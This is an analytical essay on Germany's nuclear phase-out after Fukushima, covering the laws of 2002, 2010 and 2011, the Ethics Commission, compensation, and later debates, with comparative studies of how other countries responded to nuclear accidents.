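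Yet Chernobyl did not close West Germany's reactors. *Centrales nucléaires en Allemagne / Kernkraftwerke in Deutschland* (Dokumente/Documents, 2010) lists Isar 2 and Emsland as starting up in 1988 and Neckarwestheim 2 in 1989, all after the accident. East Germany's Soviet-designed reactors closed in 1990, the year of reunification. Italy's governing coalition had depended on a party that turned against nuclear power, but German conservatives stayed in office until 1998 without needing the SPD or the Greens. The law changed only after those two parties formed a government.

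### The laws of 2002 and 2010

The new government reached an agreement with the utilities in 2000, and parliament turned it into law in April 2002. According to *After Fukushima*, an account by BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety, the law banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could generate. The limits corresponded to an average operating life of 32 years.

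The law therefore set no calendar dates. A 1,400-megawatt reactor that averages 90 per cent of full power generates

1,400 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 11 terawatt-hours a year.

A reactor that generated 11 terawatt-hours a year and had 110 left in its allowance could run for ten more years. If it stood idle for a year, it could close a year later. Owners could also transfer part of an allowance from one reactor to another. The Stade plant closed under this law in 2003 and Obrigheim in 2005.

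Merkel, a physicist by training who led the conservative Christian Democratic Union (CDU), opposed the phase-out. In 2006 she called it absurd to shut safe plants that emitted no carbon dioxide, according to DW's *Fukushima triggered Germany's nuclear phaseout* (2021). She was then governing with the SPD and could not change the law. In 2009 she formed a coalition with the Free Democrats, who also wanted to keep the reactors open, and late the next year they raised the allowances. The increase was eight years for reactors built before 1980 and 14 years for newer ones, according to World Nuclear News' *A guide*. In return, the deal included new taxes and subsidies for renewable energy.

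Merkel's government described nuclear power as a "bridging technology" that Germany would need until renewables could replace it, and kept the ban on new reactors. So even before Fukushima, both main parties expected Germany to close its plants eventually but disagreed about the date.

### From the moratorium to the Thirteenth Amendment

Merkel reversed her position on 14 March 2011, three days after the earthquake. She suspended the extension and announced a three-month moratorium while experts reviewed the safety of every German plant. The premiers of the five states with nuclear plants agreed to the review. The seven oldest reactors stopped running, and an eighth, Krümmel, was already offline. The eight reactors had a combined capacity of 8,336 megawatts, about 41 per cent of the nuclear fleet's total.

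Martin Faulstich, who chaired the government's advisory council on the environment, told Clean Energy Wire that Merkel had thought a meltdown could never happen in an advanced country such as Germany or Japan. Fukushima was also the first accident this severe in a Western-designed light-water reactor, the kind Germany used, so it was better evidence about German plants than Chernobyl.

Merkel also had an election to consider. Baden-Württemberg, a wealthy conservative state with several reactors, was due to vote on 27 March, 13 days after the moratorium, which gave her a reason to act quickly. Nearly half of the voters named energy as the most important issue. The CDU premier, Stefan Mappus, a close ally of Merkel and a strong supporter of nuclear power, lost office to Winfried Kretschmann, who became Germany's first Green state premier. The defeat gave Merkel even more reason not to restart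 the old reactors.

The Reactor Safety Commission, an expert panel that advises the environment ministry, published its first findings on 16 May. According to the German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*, the panel found that German plants appeared better prepared than Fukushima for flooding and power loss. Its other tests showed no consistent pattern by design or age. The moratorium had singled out reactors by age, so these findings gave little technical support for closing the oldest seven and keeping the rest. European stress tests later that year also found German plants robust, though emergency planning could be improved.

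A second panel, the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, reported on 30 May that Germany could and should give up nuclear power within a decade. Merkel adopted its conclusion almost at once. World Nuclear News' *Last decade of German nuclear power* quotes Astrid Petersen, who chaired Germany's nuclear society, calling the shutdown "deeply irresponsible and not ethically motivated". She pointed out that the government's own safety experts had found the plants in order.

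Parliament passed the Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act on 30 June, and it took effect on 6 August. More than 80 per cent of members voted for it, and the Left Party objected only because it wanted a faster exit and a constitutional ban on nuclear power. The amendment cancelled the extra electricity allowances of 2010, restored the 2002 allowances and added a final closing date for each reactor. The eight reactors already offline lost their permission to run. The other nine had to close in stages between 2015 and the end of 2022.

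### Why the Ethics Commission recommended closure

The Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply had 17 members, including a Catholic cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck, business executives and a trade union leader. It worked for eight weeks and wrote in its report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), that Fukushima had changed how people perceived the risks of nuclear energy but not the risks themselves.

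The commissioners gave three reasons for the change. The accident had happened in a high-tech country, so people could no longer believe that one could not happen in Germany. Weeks later, nobody could say how much damage it would do or how large an area it would affect, which made it hard to compare nuclear power with other energy sources. The tsunami was larger than the plant's designers had planned for, which showed that risk calculations depend on assumptions that may be false.

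The last reason does not fit well with the claim that only perception had changed. If engineers in Japan had underestimated a hazard, engineers elsewhere might have done the same. The accident therefore raised the best estimate of the danger at German reactors, even though it did not change the physical danger itself. That estimate should have risen only modestly, because no German plant faced a comparable earthquake or tsunami.

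The commissioners disagreed about how to judge such a risk. Some rejected nuclear power categorically. In their view, the worst possible accident had no clear limits in space or time, so nobody could weigh it against the benefits of cheap electricity, and nobody had the right to impose it on others. They also argued that engineers can learn from accidents how to make roads and buildings safer, but that a nuclear disaster would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn.

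Other members took what the report calls a relativising view. They thought that every energy source has risks and that a rational choice compares those risks, including how probable each one is. On this view, one country could reasonably keep its reactors while another closed them, depending on their alternatives. These members supported closure because they thought Germany had safer ways to generate electricity.

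Both groups agreed that a government need not choose the option with the lowest expected harm, the usual measure in risk analysis. Suppose one energy source kills one person every year through air pollution, while another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people. Each has an expected toll of one death a year. But someone who thinks a single catastrophe is worse than the same number of scattered deaths can give large accidents extra weight, for instance by raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2:

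1/100,000 × 100,000^1.2 = 10.

The second source then counts as ten times worse than the first. The commission proposed no such formula, and 1.2 is only an example. Adding such weight is a defensible value judgement, but the result depends heavily on a number nobody can measure.

The commission advised that reactors should run only until less risky sources could replace them. It thought the first eight had already met this condition because the country was managing without them. It also warned that Germany could not simply replace its reactors with fossil fuels that emit carbon dioxide or with nuclear electricity from its neighbours.

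### Did Fukushima only restore the old policy?

Germany's three newest reactors show the differences between the laws most clearly. The table's dates under the 2002 law are the closure dates that Dokumente/Documents forecast in early 2010, before the extension. The dates under the 2010 law add the extension's 14 years. Both sets of dates are approximate because those laws limited how much electricity the reactors could generate, not how long they could run.

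| Reactor | Started up | Closure under the 2002 law | Closure under the 2010 law | Deadline in the 2011 law | Actual closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isar 2 | 1988 | 2020 | 2034 | End of 2022 | April 2023 |
| Emsland | 1988 | 2020 | 2034 | End of 2022 | April 2023 |
| Neckarwestheim 2 | 1989 | 2021 | 2035 | End of 2022 | April 2023 |

The three reactors ran a year or two longer than they would have under the 2002 law, but closed 12 or 13 years earlier than they would have under the law in force on the day of the accident. At 90 per cent of full power, they would have generated about 390 terawatt-hours in those 12 or 13 years, almost three times what the whole German nuclear fleet produced in 2010.

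The older reactors fit the same pattern. The seven oldest all dated from before 1980, so with an average life of 32 years they would have closed by about 2012. The 2010 law would have kept them running until about 2020. Without that law, the accident would have brought most of their closures forward by only a year or two.

The counterfactual depends on whether the 2010 extension would have survived. Merkel's government had no plans to repeal it, but a later government might have done so. Let *p* be the chance that Germany would have returned to the 2002 law in time to affect Isar 2. If the extension had survived, the accident cost the reactor 12 years. If not, the reactor gained two years from the 2011 law. The expected loss is

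12 × (1 − *p*) − 2 × *p* = 12 − 14*p* years.

If the chance of repeal was 50 per cent, the expected loss is five years. It falls to zero only if the chance was about 86 per cent. The chance was certainly substantial, because Merkel again needed the SPD to form a government in 2013, and the SPD had helped to write the original phase-out. But the two parties might have agreed on a closing date between 2020 and 2034. The accident therefore probably shortened the newest reactors' operation by several years, although by less than the full 12.

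In some respects the 2011 law was also stricter than the one it restored. The 2002 law had let a reactor run late if it had been out of service, and had let owners use up every allowance, but the new deadlines ended that freedom. The phase-out also had much broader support after 2011. The 2002 law had lasted only until the conservatives could form a government without the SPD, but now they were committed to closure as well. In 2021 DW found that the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) was the only major party calling for a return to nuclear power.

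The Fukushima accident caused Germany to restore its earlier phase-out policy, with largely the same closing dates. The accident might well have led only to a safety review if there had been no earlier phase-out, no opposition to nuclear power growing since the 1970s and no election two weeks away.

### Compensation for the utilities

The reactors' owners sued. They had lost the extension only a few months after gaining it, but still had to pay the tax on nuclear fuel. World Nuclear News estimated that the tax, at €145 per gram of uranium, would take about half the profit of the reactors still running.

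In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the Thirteenth Amendment but found that it partly violated the owners' right to property, as the court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) explains. The judges did not regard the electricity allowances as property in their own right, so the government did not have to pay for all the electricity the 2010 law would have allowed.

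The court found that parliament had gone too far in two ways. Some owners could not use up their 2002 allowances before the new deadlines. The law also offered no compensation for investments that owners had made because of the 2010 extension and that became useless months later, according to Gleiss Lutz, the law firm that represented the utility E.ON. The court also let Vattenfall bring a complaint, even though it is wholly owned by another EU state, Sweden.

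The Federal Constitutional Court gave parliament until the end of June 2018 to correct the law. Parliament passed an amendment that July, but the court ruled in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that the amendment had never taken effect and that parliament still had to act. In 2021 the government and the utilities agreed on compensation of €2.4 billion.

This money is partly a cost of changing policy twice in a year. If Merkel had left the 2002 law alone, the owners would have had no investments in longer reactor lives to claim for. If the 2011 law had restored the allowances without adding deadlines, their case would have been much weaker.

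### Replacement power, pollution and accident risk

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated much larger costs for the country as a whole in a working paper summarised by World Nuclear News in *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. They used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how each plant would have operated if Germany had not phased out nuclear power. Demand has to be met every hour, so when a reactor closes, other plants must run more or the country must import electricity. The economists calculated this replacement power by comparing their estimates with the plants' actual output, and found that it came mainly from coal plants and net imports.

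The economists then estimated that burning more coal raised local air pollution by around 12 per cent and caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. They valued this harm at $8.7 billion a year, or nearly $8 million per death, out of a total cost of $12.2 billion. Electricity prices also rose, which increased most power producers' profits at their customers' expense. In a revised version published in 2022, the economists lowered their estimate of the total cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, most of it still from air pollution.

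Against this they set the benefit of avoiding nuclear accidents and having less waste to store. Even the largest estimates of that benefit, they found, were far below $12 billion a year. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a serious accident would cost $500 billion, and that the phase-out removed this risk at the eight reactors that closed in 2011. For the benefit to equal the cost, the yearly chance of such an accident at each reactor would have to be

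$12.2 billion / (8 × $500 billion) ≈ 0.003,

or about 1 in 330. That is about 60 times the American Reactor Safety Study's estimate for a core melt, and most core melts would do far less than $500 billion of damage. If the phase-out cost only €3 billion a year and an accident €500 billion, the necessary chance would be about 1 in 1,300, which is still high.

The main reason to be cautious about using these figures to measure Fukushima's effect is their baseline. Jarvis and his colleagues compared the phase-out with a Germany that kept its reactors, but under the 2002 law most of the first eight would have closed within a few years anyway. Much of the pollution they attribute to the phase-out would therefore have occurred without the accident in Japan. Their estimate is better evidence about whether closing reactors was wise than about how much harm the 2011 decisions added.

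The phase-out may also have encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power faster. If so, a Germany that kept its reactors running would have had less renewable electricity and burned more coal than a simple comparison implies. But the government had adopted its long-term renewable energy programme in October 2010, before the accident, so this effect was probably limited. The European Union also caps carbon emissions from power stations, so extra emissions in Germany may have led to lower emissions elsewhere. The cap does not cover the local pollutants that caused most of the estimated deaths.

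A supporter of the Ethics Commission could reply that expected costs are the wrong measure for a nuclear disaster. That is a serious disagreement about values, but it does not fix the flaw in the commission's practical argument. Both groups of commissioners supported closure on the understanding that less risky sources would replace the reactors. If coal filled much of the gap, Germany removed a small chance of a nuclear disaster but accepted a steady number of deaths from coal. It could have avoided many of those deaths by closing coal plants first.

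Supporters of the phase-out cite other benefits. The German Environment Ministry's *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power* (2026) says the phase-out made the country much safer. Jochen Flasbarth, a senior official in the ministry, told DW in 2021 that the phase-out was among the greatest contributions to consensus in post-war Germany. The power cuts that some people had predicted did not occur in the first five years, although the country's carbon emissions barely changed between 2009 and 2014.

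### The last closures and the debate since

Only the Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2 reactors were still running in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and Germany lost most of its Russian gas. Because of the energy crisis, the government let them run through the winter, then closed them on 15 April 2023, three and a half months after their original deadline.

The CDU returned to power under Friedrich Merz in 2025, again in coalition with the SPD. The CDU had proposed examining whether the most recently closed reactors could restart, but the coalition agreement left this out. Merz has complained that Germany should at least have kept its last reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout*. World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'* reports that his economy minister, Katherina Reiche, called the phase-out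 a "huge mistake" at a conference in Texas in spring 2026, when the war on Iran was driving up fuel prices.

Merz nevertheless said in March 2026 that the decision was "irreversible", although he regretted it. Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany's nuclear phaseout 'irreversible' but experts disagree* (2026) notes that he was contradicting nuclear experts and members of his own party. He has a political reason for caution, because the SPD opposes a return to nuclear power and any majority for it would need votes from the AfD, which Merz has refused to work with.

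The AfD introduced a motion that spring to return to nuclear power. Every other group on parliament's economic committee voted against it on 6 May, and the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2026) records their reasons. The conservatives said that dismantling had gone too far for a quick restart and that new plants in Britain had faced delays and steep cost increases. The Greens argued that restarting a half-dismantled reactor would amount to building a new one. The SPD objected in principle to the risks of fission and added that uranium would create new dependence on Russia. Two weeks later, the environment committee rejected a separate motion to stop dismantling nine named reactors.

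In June a group of former plant managers wrote to Merz that the recently closed reactors could run again and might lower industry's electricity prices. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) describes their letter and the report they relied on, by the Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia. According to the report, if dismantling stops in January 2027, owners could modernise up to 14 reactors, and the electricity would be cheap enough to attract investors without subsidies. The Greens had dismissed earlier work by the Radiant Energy Group as pseudoscientific, and the managers conceded that the present owners have no interest in a restart under current rules.

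New reactors face similar doubts. Markus Krebber, the head of RWE, Germany's largest electricity producer, has said that a private company cannot justify investing in small modular reactors because no supplier will guarantee the price and construction time. In September, ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reported that specialists in Reiche's own ministry thought such reactors were not yet ready for the market.

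The argument continued in November, when expert advisers to the think tank R21 called for nuclear power to play a larger part in German energy policy, Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reported. Germany's example may be losing influence abroad. In 2024 a Spanish industry representative said her country was following Germany in closing its reactors, according to Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026). But Spain's conservative parties, which support nuclear power, won the general election at the end of November 2026.

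## Why did the same accidents end some national programmes and not others?

Italy closed its nuclear plants after Chernobyl and Germany did the same after Fukushima, but most countries with reactors kept them. France continued to start up new reactors until 1999. China approved about 40 between 2022 and 2025, more than twice as many as Germany had in 2011. Austria gave up its only nuclear plant in 1978, before any of the three accidents.

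The news was much the same everywhere, so differences between the countries probably explain the different outcomes. The countries differed in how much fallout they received, how strong the opponents of nuclear power were and who supported them, whether voters could decide the matter, how much fuel they imported, and how much of their programme they had already built.

### What each country did

| Country | Main decisions | Position in 2026 |
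|---|---|---|
| Austria | Voters rejected a finished plant in 1978 | No reactors |
| Sweden | Voters chose a phase-out in 1980, which parliament set for 2010 | Six reactors; new ones allowed |
| France | Kept building after Chernobyl | 57 reactors; six more planned |
| Soviet Union and Russia | Building slowed sharply after 1986 and resumed in the 2000s | Building at home and abroad |
| Belgium | Phase-out law in 2003 | Law repealed in 2025; two reactors left |
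| Switzerland | Ten-year moratorium in 1990; voters banned new plants in 2017 | Four reactors; government wants to lift the ban |
| China | Paused approvals from March 2011 to October 2012 | World's largest building programme |
| Japan | Whole fleet idle in 2012 and again from 2013 to 2015 | 15 reactors restarted |

Austrians voted on 5 November 1978 on whether to open the finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. About 50.5 per cent voted No, a margin of some 30,000 votes, and parliament then banned nuclear power. The Socialist chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave conservatives who supported nuclear power a reason to vote No. The sociologist Michael Pollak described Austria as the only country where politics had ended a nuclear policy, at least temporarily.

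Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. In *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*, the collection that Kirchhof introduces, the historian Arne Kaijser calls it "the referendum that preserved nuclear power". All three options on the ballot involved an eventual phase-out, but the winner, with 39 per cent of the vote, let utilities finish the reactors they were building. Sweden had six reactors operating at the time of the vote and twelve by 1985. It had closed only two by 2010, when parliament dropped the phase-out and allowed replacements.

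Sweden would not have held its referendum on nuclear power without the Three Mile Island accident, according to research by Daniel Nohrstedt reviewed in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013). But Nohrstedt also concluded that the parties acted mainly from short-term political interests. The Social Democrats were divided over nuclear power, and a referendum kept the issue out of the 1979 general election.

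China's cabinet suspended approvals of new plants and ordered safety checks five days after the earthquake that caused the Fukushima accident, but builders continued work on reactors already under construction. Approvals resumed 19 months later, at first only for coastal sites. China had a longer pause from 2016 to 2018, when it approved no reactors even though there had been no accident.

Japan had 54 reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and no law closed them. Each reactor had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and by custom its owner needed the local governor's consent to restart it. After the accident, governors withheld consent, and the last reactor stopped in May 2012. Two ran again for about a year, and then Japan had no nuclear electricity for almost two years, until August 2015. Owners have permanently closed 21 of the 54 reactors, including the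 six at Fukushima Daiichi. Fifteen of the other 33 had restarted by early 2026. The latest, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, was the first that Tokyo Electric Power, which owns Fukushima Daiichi, had restarted since the accident.

Belgium's phase-out came 17 years after Chernobyl, when the Greens were in government, so it is weak evidence of the accident's effect. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Belgian government decided to keep the two youngest reactors running until 2035, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out law. In August 2025, the Swiss government proposed lifting its country's ban on new plants. Sweden has gone further by offering state loans to companies that build reactors.

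### Fallout

If radiation determined how countries responded to Chernobyl, those that received the most should have reacted most strongly. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) cites estimates that the average dose in the first year was highest in Austria, Finland and Italy, followed by West Germany, Switzerland and Sweden. Doses were relatively low in France, Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands.

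Italy and France fit the explanation, but several other countries do not. Finland shelved plans for a new reactor after Chernobyl but began building one in 2005. Sweden kept its reactors. Denmark received little fallout and had already ruled out nuclear power the year before the accident.

People could not feel the radiation, so in the first weeks they depended on what officials and journalists told them. Radiation levels varied greatly with local rain, and measurements in some parts of France reached 400 times the normal level. At Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine, children were not allowed to play on the grass and people did not eat the lettuces. Across the bridge in Strasbourg, the French authorities declared very similar lettuces harmless.

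This explanation accounts least well for the countries closest to the reactor. About 70 per cent of the fallout landed in Belarus, according to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024). Belarus has since built its first nuclear plant, whose two reactors began supplying electricity in 2020 and 2023. Ukraine kept another reactor running at the Chernobyl site until 2000. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* reported that 12 of Ukraine's 15 reactors would reach the end of their design lives by 2020, and that the government was upgrading them to run for longer. A blog post from the Kennan Institute, a research centre on the region, notes the apparent paradox that countries nearer Chernobyl seem less affected by the memory of it.

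Csereklyei checked this more formally by comparing how long each country's reactor construction slowed after Chernobyl with the distance from its capital to Pripyat, the town beside the plant. The comparison showed no discernible pattern.

### Protest and political opportunity

Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that politics explains the reactions better than radiation does. They counted the anti-nuclear protests reported from 1975 to 1989 in one national newspaper from each of four countries. After Chernobyl, protests surged in West Germany. More people also took part in Switzerland, though fewer than in West Germany. France had slightly more protests but no significant increase in the number of protesters, and nothing changed in the Netherlands. Germans in Saarbrücken demonstrated against the French plant at Cattenom, just across the border, but the plant went unchallenged in France.

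When the Chernobyl reactor exploded, the German anti-nuclear movement was already campaigning against a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria. Less than a month earlier, 80,000 people had demonstrated there. The Social Democrats had opposed the project since 1984. After the accident, the federal government said there was no acute risk to health, but it could not stop states and towns from closing playgrounds and banning the sale of fresh vegetables, which made its reassurance hard to believe.

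French opponents had no comparable allies. Many had hoped that the Socialists would stop the nuclear programme, but the party continued it almost unchanged after winning power in 1981, and the movement shrank. Every major French party still supported nuclear power after Chernobyl. In the Netherlands, the accident came shortly before an election, and the government quickly postponed its decision on two new power stations, so protesters had little left to oppose. The Swiss government did much the same in October 1986 with Kaiseraugst, its most controversial project.

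Koopmans and Duyvendak call such conditions political opportunities. A movement has an opportunity when the people in power are divided, it can find allies among them, and the decision is still open. They found that protest was highest where a movement had been moderately successful. People saw little point in protesting where they always lost, and a movement that had won its main demands found it hard to keep going.

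Their public opinion data also suggest that people's views of nuclear power depended partly on how much of it their country had built. In the table, the anti-nuclear lead is the percentage of people who found the risks unacceptable minus the percentage who found nuclear power worthwhile.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 (%) | Actual share in 1988 (%) | Anti-nuclear lead in 1978 (points) | Anti-nuclear lead in 1987 (points) |
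|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 68 | 70 | 2 | −3 |
| Belgium | 50 | 66 | 12 | 6 |
| Switzerland | 44 | 37 | −2 | 10 |
| West Germany | 47 | 34 | 11 | 19 |
| Britain | 43 | 19 | −32 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 43 | 5 | 26 | 27 |
| Italy | 43 | 0 | −24 | 46 |
| Denmark | 23 | 0 | −3 | 49 |

*The Swiss opinion figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.*

By 1987 opposition was strongest in the countries with the least nuclear power. The rank correlation between the nuclear share in 1988 and the anti-nuclear lead in 1987 is −0.85, where −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly opposite. The correlation between the 1988 share and the lead in 1978 is about +0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight countries. So opinion in 1978 did not predict how much nuclear power a country would have a decade later. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that people came to accept reactors they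 had no chance of stopping, and took an abandoned programme as proof that nuclear power was a problem.

The 1987 poll came a year after Chernobyl, so the reversal in Italy and Denmark may have occurred because the accident itself changed opinion more in countries with few reactors. Koopmans and Duyvendak also treat the gap between planned and actual nuclear power as a measure of the movements' success. They make an exception for Britain, where the industry had its own problems, but slower growth in demand reduced the need for reactors in every country. Forecasts were falling long before Chernobyl. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* reports that in 1973 the European Community expected to have 160,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1985, but by 1979 it expected only 71,000. According to the article, public opposition had a considerable effect on planning, but the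 first oil shock had also changed forecasts of demand.

Their argument also explains protest better than policy. West Germany had by far the most protest after Chernobyl, but its government closed no reactors because of it. The Netherlands had almost none, yet utilities never built the two planned stations. The Dutch government postponed its decision on them before any large protest began, because it wanted to avoid losing votes.

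### Who could stop a reactor?

Referendums did not always end nuclear programmes. Swiss voters narrowly rejected new limits on nuclear plants in 1979. In 1990 they approved a ten-year moratorium on new plants but refused, on the same day, to close existing ones. In 2016 they rejected a faster phase-out. Swedish voters chose a phase-out that first allowed the number of reactors to double. Voters were more willing to stop plants that had never run. Austrian voters blocked a finished plant, but nobody depended on its electricity yet.

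Countries also differed in how far opponents could use courts, local councils and political parties to change nuclear policy. According to Resources, protest in France was as widespread and intense as elsewhere in Europe, but none of these bodies could turn it into policy. The French government owned the electricity company and could decide on a programme and carry it out centrally. In West Germany, states licensed reactors and courts could halt construction, so opponents had many more chances to delay a plant.

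In Japan, local officials and courts could obstruct restarts even when the national government wanted to keep its reactors. The conservatives who returned to office in December 2012 favoured restarts, but governors could still withhold consent. In 2016 a district court ordered two reactors at Takahama not to run, although the regulator had approved them. China's leaders reacted as quickly as Merkel did, but they needed nobody's consent to stop approving new reactors or to start again. A government without competitive elections can therefore respond to an accident too, and it can more easily reverse its decision afterwards.

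### Imported fuel and finished reactors

France and Japan had little oil or gas of their own, and both built large fleets of reactors after the 1973 oil shock. But Denmark depended more on imported energy than any other country in the table and built no reactors. Italy also imported most of its fuel. The Netherlands and Britain both had large gas reserves, but Dutch opinion was much more hostile to nuclear power.

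Statistical evidence for the effect of fuel imports is also weak. In Csereklyei's conference slides, *Measuring the Impact of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2014), countries that relied more on imported energy started more nuclear capacity. The result was of borderline statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), and it was no longer close to significant (*p* = 0.23) once the model allowed for a general trend over time. Fuel dependence seems to have mattered more when governments reconsidered earlier decisions. After gas prices soared in 2022, Belgium extended the lives of two reactors and Japan's government pressed for more restarts.

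How much a country had already built is a better guide to whether its programme survived. A quick phase-out in the mid-1980s would have required France to replace the 65 to 70 per cent of its electricity that came from reactors. Italy had only three working reactors, which were easier to replace. Most of the cost of nuclear power is in construction, so closing a finished reactor saves little on fuel and loses all its electricity. Cancelling a planned reactor costs much less.

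Supplying much of a country's electricity did not always protect a nuclear programme. Lithuania got about 70 per cent of its electricity from two RBMK reactors at Ignalina, the same type as Chernobyl's. The European Union made their closure a condition of membership, and the second one shut at the end of 2009. Germany closed 17 reactors that had supplied about a fifth of its electricity, and Japan managed without any of its reactors for almost two years. But Japan kept most of its reactors fit to restart, so later governments could choose to bring them back, an option Germany largely lost by dismantling its own.

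Politics partly determined the size of a fleet. French opponents had few ways to delay reactors in the 1970s, so France had a large fleet by the time of Chernobyl. Danish and Dutch opponents had more success, and their governments had little to lose by stopping. Political opportunity and the number of reactors already built explain these cases better together than either does alone. Fallout explains very little, and dependence on imported fuel explains some of the reversals but few of the original decisions.

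### Did accidents slow construction worldwide?

Comparing a few countries can mislead, because it is easy to find a reason for each outcome afterwards. *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) instead uses data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. It measures how many megawatts of reactor capacity each country began building each year. The accidents it examines are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 1969 partial meltdown of a small experimental reactor at Lucens, Switzerland.

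The basic model is

log *S* = *a* × log *S*₋₁ + *b* × log *E*₋₁ + accident effects + country effect,

where *S* is the capacity started in a year, *S*₋₁ is the capacity started the year before and *E*₋₁ is the previous year's energy consumption. The country effect allows for lasting differences between, say, France and Pakistan. Each accident effect applies only for a certain number of years, which can differ between countries.

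Three Mile Island had a lasting effect in the United States but no detectable effect worldwide (coefficient −0.02). Chernobyl's coefficient was −0.82, a clearly significant fall. After Csereklyei allowed for a general downward trend, it shrank to −0.54 and was only marginally significant in the slides (*p* = 0.06). The estimated slowdown ended in China in 1995 and in India in 1999, and Japan had none. Countries that had recently started reactors were more likely to start others, which supports the idea that a large existing programme is hard to stop.

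The size of the Chernobyl effect is much less certain than its direction. Csereklyei reads −0.82 as meaning that construction starts would have been 82 per cent higher without the accident. In a model of logarithms, the usual reading is that starts fell by

1 − e^(−0.82) ≈ 0.56,

or 56 per cent, so without the accident they would have been more than twice as high. Even this is unreliable. In at least half of the observations a country started no reactors, and since zero has no logarithm, the model adds one megawatt to every figure. The size of the estimated fall may depend heavily on that choice.

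The method for choosing how long each effect lasted is also a weakness. For every country, Csereklyei ran 30,504 versions of the model with different durations and kept the one that fitted best. Testing the accidents' effects on the same data makes the results look more certain than they are. Some results are implausible, such as a lasting effect of the small Swiss accident on China. The model also shows one of the largest slowdowns after Chernobyl in France, which already had more nuclear capacity than it needed. Csereklyei thinks this surplus may explain the decline better than the accident does.

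A worldwide slowdown after 1986 cannot by itself show how much Chernobyl reduced construction, because every country heard the news and there is no unaffected group for comparison. The price of oil also fell by about half that year, which made reactors less attractive. Costs were rising, and electricity demand was growing more slowly than planners had expected. Csereklyei's estimates show construction starts weakening from 1976 or 1977, after allowing for energy consumption. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also treats the accident as only one factor. Differences between countries are more informative than the worldwide total, since Japan kept building despite the same news and oil price.

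### Democracy and fossil-fuel interests

Makarin and his colleagues proposed that coal, oil and gas interests used the fear after Chernobyl to turn democratic governments against nuclear power. Their preliminary study covers the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. They measured the yearly change in operating reactors before and after the accident, separately for the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 and the other 19.

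| Model | Democracies | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Country differences only | −0.70 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Also allowing for income per person | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Also allowing for each country's own trend | −1.01 | −0.30 |

*Change after Chernobyl in the number of reactors each country added per year. The third model leaves out income.*

The fall was larger in democracies, but they had far more reactors. In 1985 they had 294 of the world's 363, or almost 20 each, while the other countries had fewer than four each. In the model with country trends, the yearly fall was about 5 per cent of the average fleet in democracies and 8 per cent elsewhere. By this measure democracies did not react more strongly, but in the simplest model they did, so the conclusion depends on how one makes the comparison.

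Using operating reactors as the measure creates another problem. A reactor that started up in 1988 had usually been ordered in the 1970s, so the collapse in American orders between 1974 and 1978 would have slowed the growth of the fleet in the late 1980s even without the Chernobyl accident. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the fall to longer construction delays in democracies. Delays could explain a quick effect, but utilities with too much capacity also had their own reasons to slow construction.

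The evidence on fossil-fuel interests is more detailed. Makarin and colleagues compared donations from fossil-fuel companies with 37,203 individual votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress from 1979 to 2014. After Chernobyl, members who received more of this money voted for nuclear power significantly less often, and the difference was larger on close votes. Before the accident, there was no significant difference. American newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles after Chernobyl. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power than other members did.

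These results make it plausible that competitors used the accident, especially because the comparison follows the same members of Congress over time. But donors may have given more to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. Votes in Congress after 1986 also cannot explain why American utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years earlier. The earlier version of the study also found a larger slowdown in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. The cause could be lobbying or simply a cheaper fuel.

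### Deaths from the reactions

The response to an accident may have killed people in Japan as well as in Germany. When Japan's reactors stopped, utilities burned more imported fuel and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people then used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. The paper estimated that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident itself, and so concluded that stopping nuclear production did too.

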